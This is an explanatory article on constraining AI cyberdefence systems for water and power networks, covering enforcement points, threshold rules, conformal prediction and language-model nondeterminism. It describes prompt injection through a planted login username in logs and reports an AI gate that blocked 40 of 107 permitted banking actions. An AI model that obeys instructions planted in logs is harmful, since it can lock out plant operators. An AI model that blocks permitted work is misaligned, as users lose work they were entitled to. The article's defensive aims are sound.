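# Deterministic, formally verifiable constraints on AI systems that defend critical infrastructure

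## AI defenders and the systems they protect

An AI defender is a system that uses machine learning or a language model to detect intrusions in a computer network and choose responses to them. Some AI defenders act without waiting for human approval, blocking traffic, disconnecting machines or restarting controllers. If the network runs a power grid or a waterworks, a wrong choice can stop the service the defender is meant to protect. One proposed remedy is to use deterministic, formally verifiable constraints. These are fixed rules that always produce the same verdict for the same action in the same circumstances. Engineers can also prove in advance that the rules have certain properties, such as never allowing a particular kind of action.

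### The plant and its network

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. The standard control device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that continuously repeats a short cycle of reading sensors, computing, and sending signals to valves, pumps or breakers. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, a small purification plant that makes five gallons of drinking water a minute and has a dedicated PLC for each stage. An intruder who takes over a PLC, or the network around it, can keep a valve from opening or make a tank look emptier than it is. The false reading is worse because even a controller that works as designed will then overfill the tank.

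Operators seldom deal with a PLC directly. They work at supervisory hosts, which are ordinary computers of two main kinds. A human–machine interface (HMI) shows levels and pressures and accepts commands, while an engineering workstation is where engineers write PLC programs and load them. The Purdue model, a standard way to lay out industrial networks, puts office computers at the top level, followed by the supervisory hosts, the PLCs and the physical equipment. Firewalls between the levels are meant to keep an infected office laptop from reaching a PLC, but this separation has weakened as companies connect office and plant networks to collect data. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) lists this convergence among the causes of a rise in attacks on OT, and cites an industry estimate that these attacks grew by more than 90% a year between 2019 and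 2023. Attacks on office systems are still more numerous and far more familiar.

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic or logs and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. People used to respond to these alerts themselves, but software now does much of this work by running playbooks, which are scripts of the form "if this alert, then block that address". Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks across many security tools at once.

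Language-model agents are a newer kind of defender. Such an agent is a text-predicting model that uses tools in a loop. It reads an alert, issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command. Its particular weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. A defender is especially vulnerable because most of its work is reading what attackers write. For example, someone could attempt a login with a username that is a sentence telling the reader to disable the night operator's account. The detection system would log the failed attempt, and an agent with the power to disable accounts would read the sentence in the log and might follow it.

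### Binding actions

A binding action takes effect on the network or plant without further human approval, whereas a recommendation leaves that last step to a person. In a multinational exercise that Argonne National Laboratory describes, six teams had to keep the networks and power of an imaginary military base running while attacking one another. Three of the teams had the laboratory's prototype cyberdefence agent, which helped them understand the attacks and the attackers. An error in that role wastes some of the team's time and may lead to a bad decision, but the team still chooses how to respond.

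A playbook step can also take effect with nobody watching, but a person decided beforehand which response goes with which trigger, and the software only carries it out faster. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper on energy systems and smart grids, distinguishes this "deterministic if–then execution" from choice by context, where the system weighs the situation and picks among several permitted responses. The paper reserves the word "agentic" for systems that choose by context, which excludes both fixed playbooks and platforms that ask for confirmation.

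The paper sorts defenders into three levels. Current systems run rules and playbooks at machine speed. Emerging ones adapt their response to context within tight limits. Fully agentic systems, which select responses with no person involved at the time, remain "largely conceptual or early stage". Most real deployments in critical infrastructure are near the lowest level. The levels are less distinct than this scheme suggests. In the paper's smart-grid scenario, predefined policies and confidence thresholds determine when containment starts. "If the score exceeds the threshold, isolate the segment" is an if–then rule, but the learned score determines whether it triggers.

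Binding actions differ a good deal in how easily someone can take them back and in what they do to the physical process. A rough ranking, mildest first:

| Action | What undoes it | Effect on the physical process |
|---|---|---|
| Block a network address | Deleting the firewall rule | None directly; operators lose readings if the address belongs to a plant machine |
| Revoke an account | Restoring the account | None directly; may lock out the engineer on call |
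| Isolate a host | Reconnecting it after a check | PLCs keep running; operators lose the view and controls that host gave them |
| Restart a PLC | Nothing gives back the gap in control | Valves and pumps hold, stop or go to a default position until the program runs again |
| Open a breaker | Reclosing it, once conditions on both sides allow | Equipment that depends on that circuit loses power at once |

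The order usually holds, but it can reverse under unusual conditions. Restarting the PLC of an idle pump does less harm than revoking an operator's account during an emergency. A rule based only on the type of action will therefore sometimes give the wrong result, and a better rule must also use the plant's current state as an input.

### A small network with seven choices

Le and Stadler, who work at KTH in Stockholm, built a small test network that follows the Purdue model. At the top is an enterprise subnet with office machines. Below it, the supervisory subnet holds three hosts, two HMIs and one engineering workstation. The control subnet holds two PLCs, each of which runs one water tank. Any of the three supervisory hosts can monitor and command either tank through its PLC, so an intruder who controls one host can reach both tanks. The network is emulated, with every host, PLC and tank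 running as a software container. The PLC software and the industrial protocol (Modbus TCP) are realistic, but there are no physical tanks.

The attacker starts with a foothold in the enterprise subnet and needs five moves to do damage. It scans the supervisory subnet for hosts, scans one host for weaknesses, breaks in, studies how that host commands the PLCs, and then tampers with a tank. It can break in by guessing a weak password or, on the workstation, by exploiting a known flaw in the file-sharing software. Each move takes 30 seconds in the emulation, so if nobody interferes and the first break-in attempt works, the first tank is corrupted after two and a half minutes. A real intruder's moves would vary in length.

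The defender sees none of these moves. It gets counts of data packets between the subnets and to and from individual machines, and ordinary plant work moves those counts too. In each period it picks one of seven actions:

- do nothing and keep watching;
- reset one of the three supervisory hosts;
- reset one of the two tank processes;
- reset everything, meaning all three hosts and both processes.

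A reset reboots the machine, gives it new login credentials and changes its network address. This disconnects the intruder, but it also temporarily disconnects everyone else. After a PLC reset, the HMIs and the workstation can't communicate with the PLC until they receive its new address. Le and Stadler note that a reset can temporarily disrupt industrial operations.

In the table's terms, resetting a host is close to isolating it, and resetting a tank process is close to restarting a PLC. The model assumes that a reset immediately returns a corrupted process to normal, but a real tank that has overflowed or taken in too much of a chemical stays that way after its controller reboots. The defender learns when to use each action through reinforcement learning, by trial and error against simulated attacks. Le and Stadler list as a limitation that the work does not yet consider operational safety.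 Each reset is penalized in training, which discourages needless ones, but no rule forbids resetting everything when doing so would be dangerous.

### Speed against availability

The argument for letting a machine act alone is mostly about time, and a recent test by Booz Allen, an American defence and technology consultancy, supports it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the firm set AI models to attack an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory in eight scenarios, and that the models met every objective. Starting from a compromise at the network's perimeter, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way through unfamiliar systems and adapted when blocked. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same time and describes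 the attackers as frontier models, the most capable available. A Japanese news article, *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (セキュリティ対策Lab, 2026), reports that the physical equipment they manipulated included a robot arm.

Sixteen minutes is short, but much longer than the times cited in some arguments for automation. Yazdinejad and his co-authors write that a smart grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. The laboratory result does not support the millisecond claim. Over 16 minutes an alert operator could pull a cable, provided that someone had noticed the intrusion, which is often the slow part. The result does support automatic detection and a response within a minute or two. Adaptation also matters, because an attacker that tries another route when blocked will eventually find one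 that a fixed playbook does not cover.

Booz Allen has an interest in the conclusion because it sells managed security monitoring and a testbed platform for cyber-physical systems, both of which appear in its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*. Its separate report on ordinary network intrusion, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), urges the United States to accelerate machine-speed defence. The firm tested 18 American and Chinese models for that report, and its own counter-AI playbooks cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. If that result holds outside the firm's tests, it supports preparation at least as much as it supports giving a defender discretion. Industry opinion also favours faster defence. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which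 draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warned that attackers with AI are outpacing traditional defences and asked for policies that enable AI-assisted defence in OT.

In a plant, however, availability comes first. A security tool that cuts off an office laptop by mistake may waste someone's afternoon, but one that restarts a PLC by mistake can leave a town without water pressure. Yazdinejad and his co-authors argue for fast response because even seconds of disruption can cause outages, safety hazards and financial loss. The same applies to disruption that the defender causes. If suspicious traffic alone can trigger the defender to reset everything, an attacker may not need to reach the tanks to disrupt the plant.

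Le and Stadler point out that established security guidelines for operational technology leave response largely to human operators. Government guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, also calls for oversight mechanisms. In the smart-grid scenario, the system would typically be allowed to block or reroute network traffic automatically, but it would need a person's authorization to change the logic of protection relays (the devices that trip breakers when they sense a fault) or to switch physical equipment.

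In CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, Scott Orton, chief executive of Owl Cyber Defense, argues for fast AI-driven defences with hard limits. In his example, an AI-driven attack on a municipal water supply manipulates valves and pumps in milliseconds. A human security team might take hours to recognise the pattern, while an AI-driven defence could isolate the affected segments in seconds. Orton therefore wants people to set strategy and leave tactical decisions to the AI. But AI is probabilistic, and law and safety certification depend on testable systems with predictable outcomes. He would leave the AI's reasoning unconstrained and "build a deterministic fortress around it", with strict, inspected interfaces between the AI and everything else. Owl sells devices that control what data may pass between networks, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

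The proposal is sound in one respect, since checking what a system does is easier than understanding how it reasons. However, the water example is hypothetical, and it assumes that isolating a segment preserves operations, which is the point in doubt. A boundary device can confirm that an order to isolate is well formed and comes from the right sender. But whether the plant can tolerate isolation at that moment depends on its pumps and tank levels, and a device without that data will pass a harmful order as readily as a good one.

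### Proposer, enforcement point, actuator

The architecture that follows from this has three parts. The proposer is the learned model, and the design assumes that it may be wrong, or that an attacker may have fooled it. It has no power of its own and can only suggest an action. Every suggestion goes to the enforcement point, a separate and much simpler component that applies the policy, a set of written, machine-readable rules. The enforcement point allows the action, blocks it, alters it or escalates it to a person. Only then does an order reach the actuator, which here means whatever carries the order out: a firewall, an account server, a PLC. (Plant engineers use the same word for valves and pumps.)

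Suppose the KTH defender sat behind such a component, and the policy's only rule was that at least one PLC must be running at all times. The proposer detects a burst of traffic and proposes resetting everything. The enforcement point either blocks the command, because it would take down both PLCs together, or changes it to reset only the supervisory hosts. It does not have to determine whether there is an attack, so it responds the same way if the proposer has mistaken heavy legitimate traffic for an attack or followed an instruction that someone planted in a log.

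The arrangement works only if the proposer cannot bypass the enforcement point. A proposer that holds an administrator's password for the PLCs can do so, so the passwords must be kept on the other side of the enforcement point, out of the proposer's reach. Even the one-rule policy requires more than a list of forbidden actions. Suppose the proposer suggests resetting the first PLC, which is allowed, and 30 seconds later suggests resetting the second. The second reset is allowed only if the first PLC has finished restarting, so the enforcement point needs a reliable report from the first PLC that its program is running again.

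## Acting on a probability threshold

### From packet counts to a belief

Every 30 seconds, the learned defender in the KTH network receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, one for each of the three supervisory hosts' traffic with the enterprise subnet, and one for each of the two PLCs' traffic with the supervisory subnet. It must use these counts to estimate how far an attack has progressed and whether a reset is worth the disruption.

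Le and Stadler model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions when a system's true state is hidden. Each host is undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited (the intruder has broken in) or inspected (the intruder has also learned how the host commands the PLCs). Each tank process is either working or corrupted. The state also includes the attacker's latest move, for a total of 7,500 possible states.

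The defender keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every state, and updates it each period. It first moves the belief forward using a model of how the attacker's move and its own last action change the system. It then multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the new packet counts in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

bₜ₊₁(s) ∝ Z(o | s, d) × Σ T(s | s′, d) bₜ(s′)

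Here b is the belief, T the model of how states change, Z the probability of seeing counts o, and d the defender's action. The sum runs over all earlier states s′. Suppose the defender puts the probability of a scan at 10%, and then a burst of traffic arrives that is eight times as likely during a scan as without one. The odds of a scan rise from 1:9 to 8:9, so the probability rises to 47%.

An exact update has to go through every pair of states, about 56 million of them, so Le and Stadler approximate it with a particle filter, which holds 500 complete guesses about the state. Each period, the filter moves every guess forward one step and favours those that fit the new counts. If 200 of the 500 guesses have the workstation exploited, the belief that it is exploited is 40%. The approximation is coarse for low probabilities, because a state with a true probability well below 1 in 500 will often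 match none of the guesses.

A small neural network reads the resulting probabilities for each host, each tank and the attacker's last move and picks one of the seven actions. Le and Stadler trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A training run covers 50,000 simulated episodes of 100 periods each, and the policy converges in about an hour on a laptop processor.

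### Training data and results

To give the simulator realistic packet counts, Le and Stadler ran the emulated network for 40,000 periods, or 14 days, and recorded the traffic. They estimate that learning how the counts depend on the full state and the defender's action would take about 100 million measurements, or roughly a century at 30 seconds each. They therefore made the counts depend only on the attacker's current move. In this simplified model, an intruder who has broken into a host and then waits produces the same traffic as no intruder, so only evidence from earlier periods distinguishes the two cases.

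Each learned policy ran against three attackers on the emulated network, for 20 episodes per attacker, with 50 minutes of network time per episode. The opportunistic attacker takes the shortest route to a tank, the explorative one studies the hosts first, and the adaptive one avoids machines that the defender has recently reset.

The policy with the particle filter had the lowest costs of the three learned policies against every attacker. Its costs were close to those of an idealized defender that sees the true state. The other two used raw packet counts without a belief, and the one that saw four periods of counts tended to do worse than the one that saw a single period. The particle-filter policy also did better than a simple threshold rule against all three attackers, though Le and Stadler tested this only in simulation. Costs on the emulated network were somewhat higher than in simulation,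 as they had expected.

These are good results for a small network, but they rest on a generous assumption. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the best-performing defender's filter updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behaviour. Le and Stadler did not study other network layouts or types of attack. Every episode also included an attacker, so the experiment measures how well the defender responds to an attack, but not how often it would restart a healthy tank when there is no attack.

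Le and Stadler plan to add the missing safety constraints when they move to an industrial testbed with a partner. Until then, only the penalty for resetting discourages a dangerous reset.

### A tank restart at 30%

A reader can check the threshold rule's decisions by hand. In each period, the defender incurs a penalty of 1.5 for an exploited host, 3.5 for an inspected host and 10 for a corrupted tank process. Resetting a host carries a penalty of 2, and resetting a process carries a penalty of 3. For each machine, the rule multiplies the penalty for each state by the believed probability of that state and adds the results. A machine is eligible for a reset when this expected penalty exceeds the penalty for resetting it. The rule gives tank processes priority over hosts and resets only the machine with the highest score.

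Suppose the defender holds these beliefs about the workstation and one of the HMIs:

| State of the host | Cost per period | Workstation | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered or discovered | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Scanned | 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| Exploited | 1.5 | 30% | 70% |
| Inspected | 3.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Expected cost | | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Decision (threshold 2) | | Reset | Wait |

The HMI is the more likely of the two to have an intruder on it (90% against 80%), but the rule leaves it running. Even a host that is certainly exploited but not yet inspected scores only 1.5, so the rule never resets it. The rule counts losses from a single period and ignores what the intruder will do next. A trained policy accounts for later losses, which is probably part of why it performs better.

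For a tank, a corrupted process costs 10 and a working one costs nothing, so the expected cost is 10 times the probability of corruption. This exceeds the reset cost of 3 once the probability is above 30%. At 31%, the rule restarts a process that the defender estimates is probably working properly. If the estimates are accurate, about seven in ten restarts made just above the threshold will interrupt a healthy process.

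This is reasonable if a restart is less than a third as bad as one more period of corruption, but the designers chose that ratio. If they set the penalty for a process reset at 8, the threshold would be 80%. At any penalty above 10, the rule would never restart a tank. A high enough penalty can therefore work as a prohibition in this simple rule, but it also rules out harmless restarts. To forbid restarts only when, say, the tank is nearly full, the model would need to include the water level, and it contains only "working" and "corrupted". With the trained network, even a blanket prohibition is unreliable, because a high penalty makes an action rare in training but doesn't remove it from the list of seven actions.

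### When attacks are rare

The accuracy of a belief that an attack is under way depends on the assumption about how common attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a small office network. It assumes two intrusions a day and a million daily log records, grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, so an alarm would have about a 2% chance of being real.

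For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector has to catch every attack and wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. If it catches only 70% of attacks, the share falls to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because nearly all the events the detector examines are harmless. Two intrusions a day is a high figure for a waterworks, and if attacks are rarer, the share of real alarms is lower.

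The same arithmetic applies to newer detectors on industrial networks. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes a detector for floods of traffic meant to overload a network. On one public dataset, it missed 0.08% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.61% of harmless traffic. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, these rates would give about two false alerts a second at the 340 flows a second sustained on the paper's testbed, and fewer than 2% of alerts would be real. On a second dataset, the same design made five false alarms in 242,315 harmless samples, so about 83% of its alerts would be real at the same attack rate. The share of real alerts at a plant would depend on how closely its traffic resembled each dataset.

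Records from working security teams look worse than Axelsson's example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason, such as an administrator doing unusual but legitimate work. A more sensitive detector would not help with those, because the existing detector already identified the activity correctly and lacked only the information about whether it was allowed.

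One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to both acting on every signal and ignoring signals. A second alarm can greatly raise the probability of an attack. Suppose an alarm is 700 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, and two events in 100,000 are attacks. After one alarm the probability of an attack is 1.4%, and after two independent alarms it is about 91%. The 91% figure does not hold if the alarms share a cause. A backup job that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence of an attack.

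### Confidence levels in commercial products

Vendors already sell automatic containment, mostly for office networks, and describe the thresholds in their documentation. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security suite, can cut off a device, block an address or disable a user account. Microsoft's documentation puts the confidence level for containment at 99% or higher, based on production data. "Confidence" here means the detector's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, which is the quantity Axelsson calculated. It measures past performance across many cases, not the probability that a particular laptop is compromised.

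To reach 99% precision in Axelsson's office, even a detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag only about one in five million harmless events. That helps to explain why Microsoft combines signals from devices, accounts and email into one incident before acting, and first tests new detectors in an audit mode. But the 99% figure may not hold at a new site. If a plant has the same rate of false alarms as Microsoft's average customer but attacks are 20 times rarer there, precision falls from 99% to about 83%.

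Microsoft's automatic device isolation, announced in August 2026, applies the same 99% threshold and is limited to workstations. The announcement describes one customer incident in which isolation took 128 seconds from the first detection, including 102 seconds to correlate alerts and choose a response. Isolation is time-limited, and staff can lift it early. Microsoft's configuration guide explains how to exempt groups of devices, although the product overview recommends against exemptions because they weaken protection. A plant operator would still have good reason to exempt the machines that run the process.

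Other vendors use scores that are harder to interpret. Vectra AI's *Host Lockdown (EDR)* describes a feature that isolates a machine for between one and 72 hours once its privilege, threat and certainty scores all pass limits that the customer sets. Juniper's *Host Details* uses a scale from 0 to 10 and lists machines at level 7 or above as automatically blocked. Neither document gives an error rate for its scores. CrowdStrike advertises over 98% accuracy for an AI agent that triages alerts, measured against its own analysts' decisions, and leaves customers to decide what happens after the verdict. Accuracy is a weaker claim than precision, because a program that dismisses every alert is 99% accurate when only one alert in a hundred is real.

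An automated system can also make many mistakes at once. In April 2025 a new Microsoft tool for revoking leaked credentials wrongly flagged legitimate users as high risk, leading to account lockouts at many organizations. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, Microsoft attributed the problem to internal token logging errors. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes an administrator who saw no other sign of trouble on the affected accounts, whose risk had gone "from zero to high". This tool is a different product from attack disruption, but the incident illustrates a general weakness of average error rates, which don't show whether errors happen together. A system that is wrong once in a hundred times may still lock out a whole shift of operators in one morning if its mistakes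 are not spread over the year.

### What a threshold can guarantee

Designers can put a formal limit on average harm through constrained reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to keep the expected cost of an episode within a budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy can meet that budget even if one episode in ten costs 100, as long as the other nine average no more than about 16. The paper adds that a common training method does not guarantee that a neural network policy will meet even the average limit.

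*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result: with high probability, every policy its method selects during learning stays within the budget. The high probability applies to the learning process, and the budget is still an average over runs, so the result doesn't guarantee that each run is probably safe. Le and Stadler's defender is trained only to minimize total cost, so it has no such budget.

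A different approach, conformal prediction, limits the error rate of a detector. It uses a trained classifier and a few hundred labelled examples that the classifier has not seen. The method gives each example a score, which is higher when the classifier rates the correct label as a worse fit. For a 95% guarantee with 300 examples, the cutoff is the 286th smallest score. For new traffic, the method returns every label that scores at or below the cutoff, which may be one label, several or none. This set will contain the correct label at least 95% of the time for any classifier and any data distribution, as long as the new traffic and the examples are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

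An attacker can break that condition. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) randomly altered features that an attacker controls, such as packet counts and durations. On one benchmark, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label fell from the nominal 95% to 39%. Recalibrating on traffic altered in the same way brought it back to 95%, but the sets then contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels. A defender has little basis for a response if it learns only that the traffic is either harmless or one of three kinds of attack.

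Ordinary change has a similar effect. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists firmware updates and new user behaviour among the causes of drift, and uses conformal scores to detect drift and trigger retraining. *HIDBench* (2026) tests language models as intrusion detectors. Their average precision fell from 0.839 on an older version of one dataset to 0.237 on a newer version, in which several attacks overlapped.

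Even a guarantee that holds perfectly does not rule out a particular action. If 1% of containments are mistaken and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 containments is 63%. A higher threshold lowers that chance but does not eliminate it. A more basic problem is that some actions are dangerous even when the detector is right.

Suppose the estimated probability of corruption is 60% for one tank and 50% for the other. The threshold rule resets the first tank's process immediately and the second 30 seconds later. Even if both estimates are accurate, this can break the earlier policy of keeping at least one PLC running. The simulator would not record a problem, because in the model every reset takes effect at once.

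### The case for thresholds

A threshold rule can nevertheless be optimal. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, in a model where the defender chooses when to take a single defensive action, some optimal policy acts when the probability that an intrusion has started exceeds a fixed value. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extends the result to several defensive actions, with a threshold for each. "Optimal" here means that the policy achieves the highest expected reward in a model that distinguishes little more than whether an intrusion is under way.

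Probability thresholds also seem hard to replace for detection. Packet counts do not prove that an intruder is present. A fixed rule such as "isolate any host with five failed logins" always gives the same answer to the same input, but it still isolates the hosts of employees who forget their passwords and misses intruders who have stolen one. Like any other detector, it has an error rate, and often nobody has measured it. A calibrated threshold at least comes with a number that the operator can check against the plant's own records.

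Some of the weaknesses can also be partly repaired. Li found that the rate could be as low as 48% for rare kinds of attack even when the overall rate was near 95%, and that calibrating each kind separately raised the worst case to 94% or more. Li also proves that an attacker cannot weaken the guarantee if the detector uses only features the attacker cannot influence. In the tests, none of 180 attempts changed those features. Using only these features lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points, and the proof depends on correctly identifying which features the attacker can influence. When the method returns anything other than a single label, Li's system passes the case to a human analyst.

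The value of a guaranteed error rate depends on the action. At 99% precision, blocking an outside address for an hour is easy to justify, since an occasional wrong block does little harm and an operator can lift it. That precision alone does not justify opening a breaker, because whether the circuit can safely lose power depends on what it is supplying at that moment, not on how good the evidence about the intruder is.

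## What "deterministic" means for a defender

The usual alternative to a probability threshold is a "deterministic" rule, but people use that word for at least four different properties. A system can have some of them without the others.

### Four properties

Repeatability means that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a repeatable step as

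sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, xₖ)

Here s is the state, x is the input and f is a function, so each pair of state and input leads to exactly one next state.

A decision follows explicit rules if someone wrote down the conditions for it in advance and a reader can trace the decision back to those conditions. Yazdinejad and colleagues call playbooks "deterministic" in this sense.

A guaranteed response time is a deadline that the system meets in every case, not just on average. If the deadline is 50 milliseconds, a single 60-millisecond response breaks the guarantee.

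An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. For an AI defender, a useful invariant holds whatever the proposer suggests, even if an attacker controls the proposer. To prove an invariant, engineers show that the condition holds at the start and that no possible next step makes it false. Some events are outside the defender's control. For example, a power cut can stop both PLCs in the KTH network, so the enforcement point can guarantee only that its own orders never stop the last running PLC, not that one is always running.

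Auditing, certification and safety require different combinations of these. An auditor has to establish why an action went ahead, which requires explicit rules and a complete record but not a repeatable model. Certification happens before deployment, so an assessor who relies on tests needs the certified component to be repeatable. Otherwise, passing a test is weak evidence of how the component will behave in use. Safety requires the invariant and often a deadline as well, since a command to close a valve has to arrive before the tank overflows.

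### Hard cases

| System | Repeatable | Explicit rules | Guaranteed time | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with sampling switched off | Only on a specially configured server | No | No | No |
| KTH threshold rule | Only if the belief is repeatable too | For the last step only | Possible, since the computation is short | No |
| Random proposer behind a fixed filter | The filter is, the whole system isn't | For the filter | Only with a default action at the deadline | Yes, for what the filter checks |
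| Rule table with a wrong entry | Yes | Yes | Usually easy to provide | Not if the wrong entry breaks it |

The threshold rule is a fixed function of a belief, but a particle filter uses random draws to compute that belief. A single particle can determine whether the belief about a tank process crosses the 30% threshold, so two runs on identical packet counts can produce different results unless they use the same random draws.

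A rule table can be deterministic and still be wrong. Suppose one entry restarts a PLC whenever its level reading drops to zero. A broken sensor that reads zero will trigger the restart every time and leave a clear audit trail.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured something similar in two AI gates that allow, block or send for review the actions a banking assistant proposes. Each gate judged 108 constructed situations three times. The more consistent gate gave its most common verdict for a situation 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its verdicts matched the written rules. The other gate's figures were 93.1% and 82.6%. In 46 situations, the more consistent gate gave the same wrong answer all three times. Some of these errors were excess caution, as it approved none of the forbidden actions but blocked 40 of 107 permitted ones. It also approved 36 of 108 proposals that lacked required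 evidence.

### Why a language model varies with sampling off

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the server normally samples one at random, favouring high scores. Identical requests often get different replies even when sampling is off and the server always picks the highest-scoring token.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts and adds up in parallel.

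How it splits them depends on the batch, the group of requests the server processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request lands in. The software developer Willison quotes a 2025 post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies varying server load as the primary cause and adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

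A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, as "isolate" and "monitor" could be in a defender. But once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens and then diverged quickly after the first mismatch.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by running three small models on four sets of problems, with sampling off, on three types of GPU. The text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and problem set. On a single GPU type, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of replies.

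### What reproducible inference costs

Engineers can remove the effect of the batch by making the GPU add in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports one test in which 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the first published version. Even with sampling on, the same input and random seed (the number that starts the random generator) always give the same reply.

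Making one request repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, one of which needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape and discards everything after a mismatch. It recomputes tokens only for requests that need repeatability.

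*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead pads every batch to the same size while the model is generating output. On one large model, a step that produces one token for each request took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with padding. A 50-token command would take about 1.0, 4.4 and 1.6 seconds respectively, plus the time to process the prompt. None of these response times is guaranteed. The padded system processes prompts one at a time, so a short request behind a long one has to wait.

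A defender with a dedicated server could avoid the batching problem by handling one request at a time. Gond and colleagues reject this for shared servers because it wastes so much capacity, but a single waterworks may not need that capacity.

Zhao and colleagues guarantee the same output only when the model weights, settings, hardware and software stay the same, so replacing a GPU or installing an update can change the answer. Cooper and colleagues extend repeatability across GPU types by fixing the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. This removed all differences between GPU types in eleven of their twelve combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, the outputs for one problem still differed because of a near-tie and a part of the model where they had not fixed the order of addition.

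They also found a simpler source of variation in the date that one model's prompt template inserts. When a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different results on different GPUs. A defender processes log entries with timestamps, so it will rarely receive exactly the same input twice.

### Repeating a decision and verifying it

Repeatable inference is useful in audits. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a checker can rerun the model once and test for exact equality. A match is good evidence that the logged decision came from that model and that input, so the check would help expose a swapped model or an altered log. A match doesn't show that the decision was safe, because a dangerous decision would also match its rerun.

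A match also reveals little about untried inputs. Khatchadourian changed only the identifiers and layout of the data that the two banking gates read. Layout changes altered the more repeatable gate's decisions about 8 percentage points more often than the other gate's, after allowing for each gate's ordinary variation. An attacker who can write to a log can make many such changes.

Even for one input, a few matching runs are weak evidence of determinism. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, calculates that a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% will give the same answer in all three of three runs 73% of the time.

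Verification means showing that a property holds for every input within stated limits. This is far easier for a small filter than for a language model. For example, a filter might have as its only inputs whether each of the two PLCs in the KTH network is running and which of seven possible actions the defender proposes. It would have 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 cases, which a person could check by hand. For larger filters, engineers can use software to compute the permitted actions from a model of the plant.

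### Letting the model vary

Mandl and colleagues conclude that a process can be controlled even if its model isn't repeatable. They call their approach controlled non-determinism. Before a run, the designers list the properties of the result that matter to later steps, set conditions on those properties, and record the model version, prompt and settings. The model may then take any path inside a bounded region, the "Deterministic Envelope". An exit check accepts the result only if the listed properties meet the conditions.

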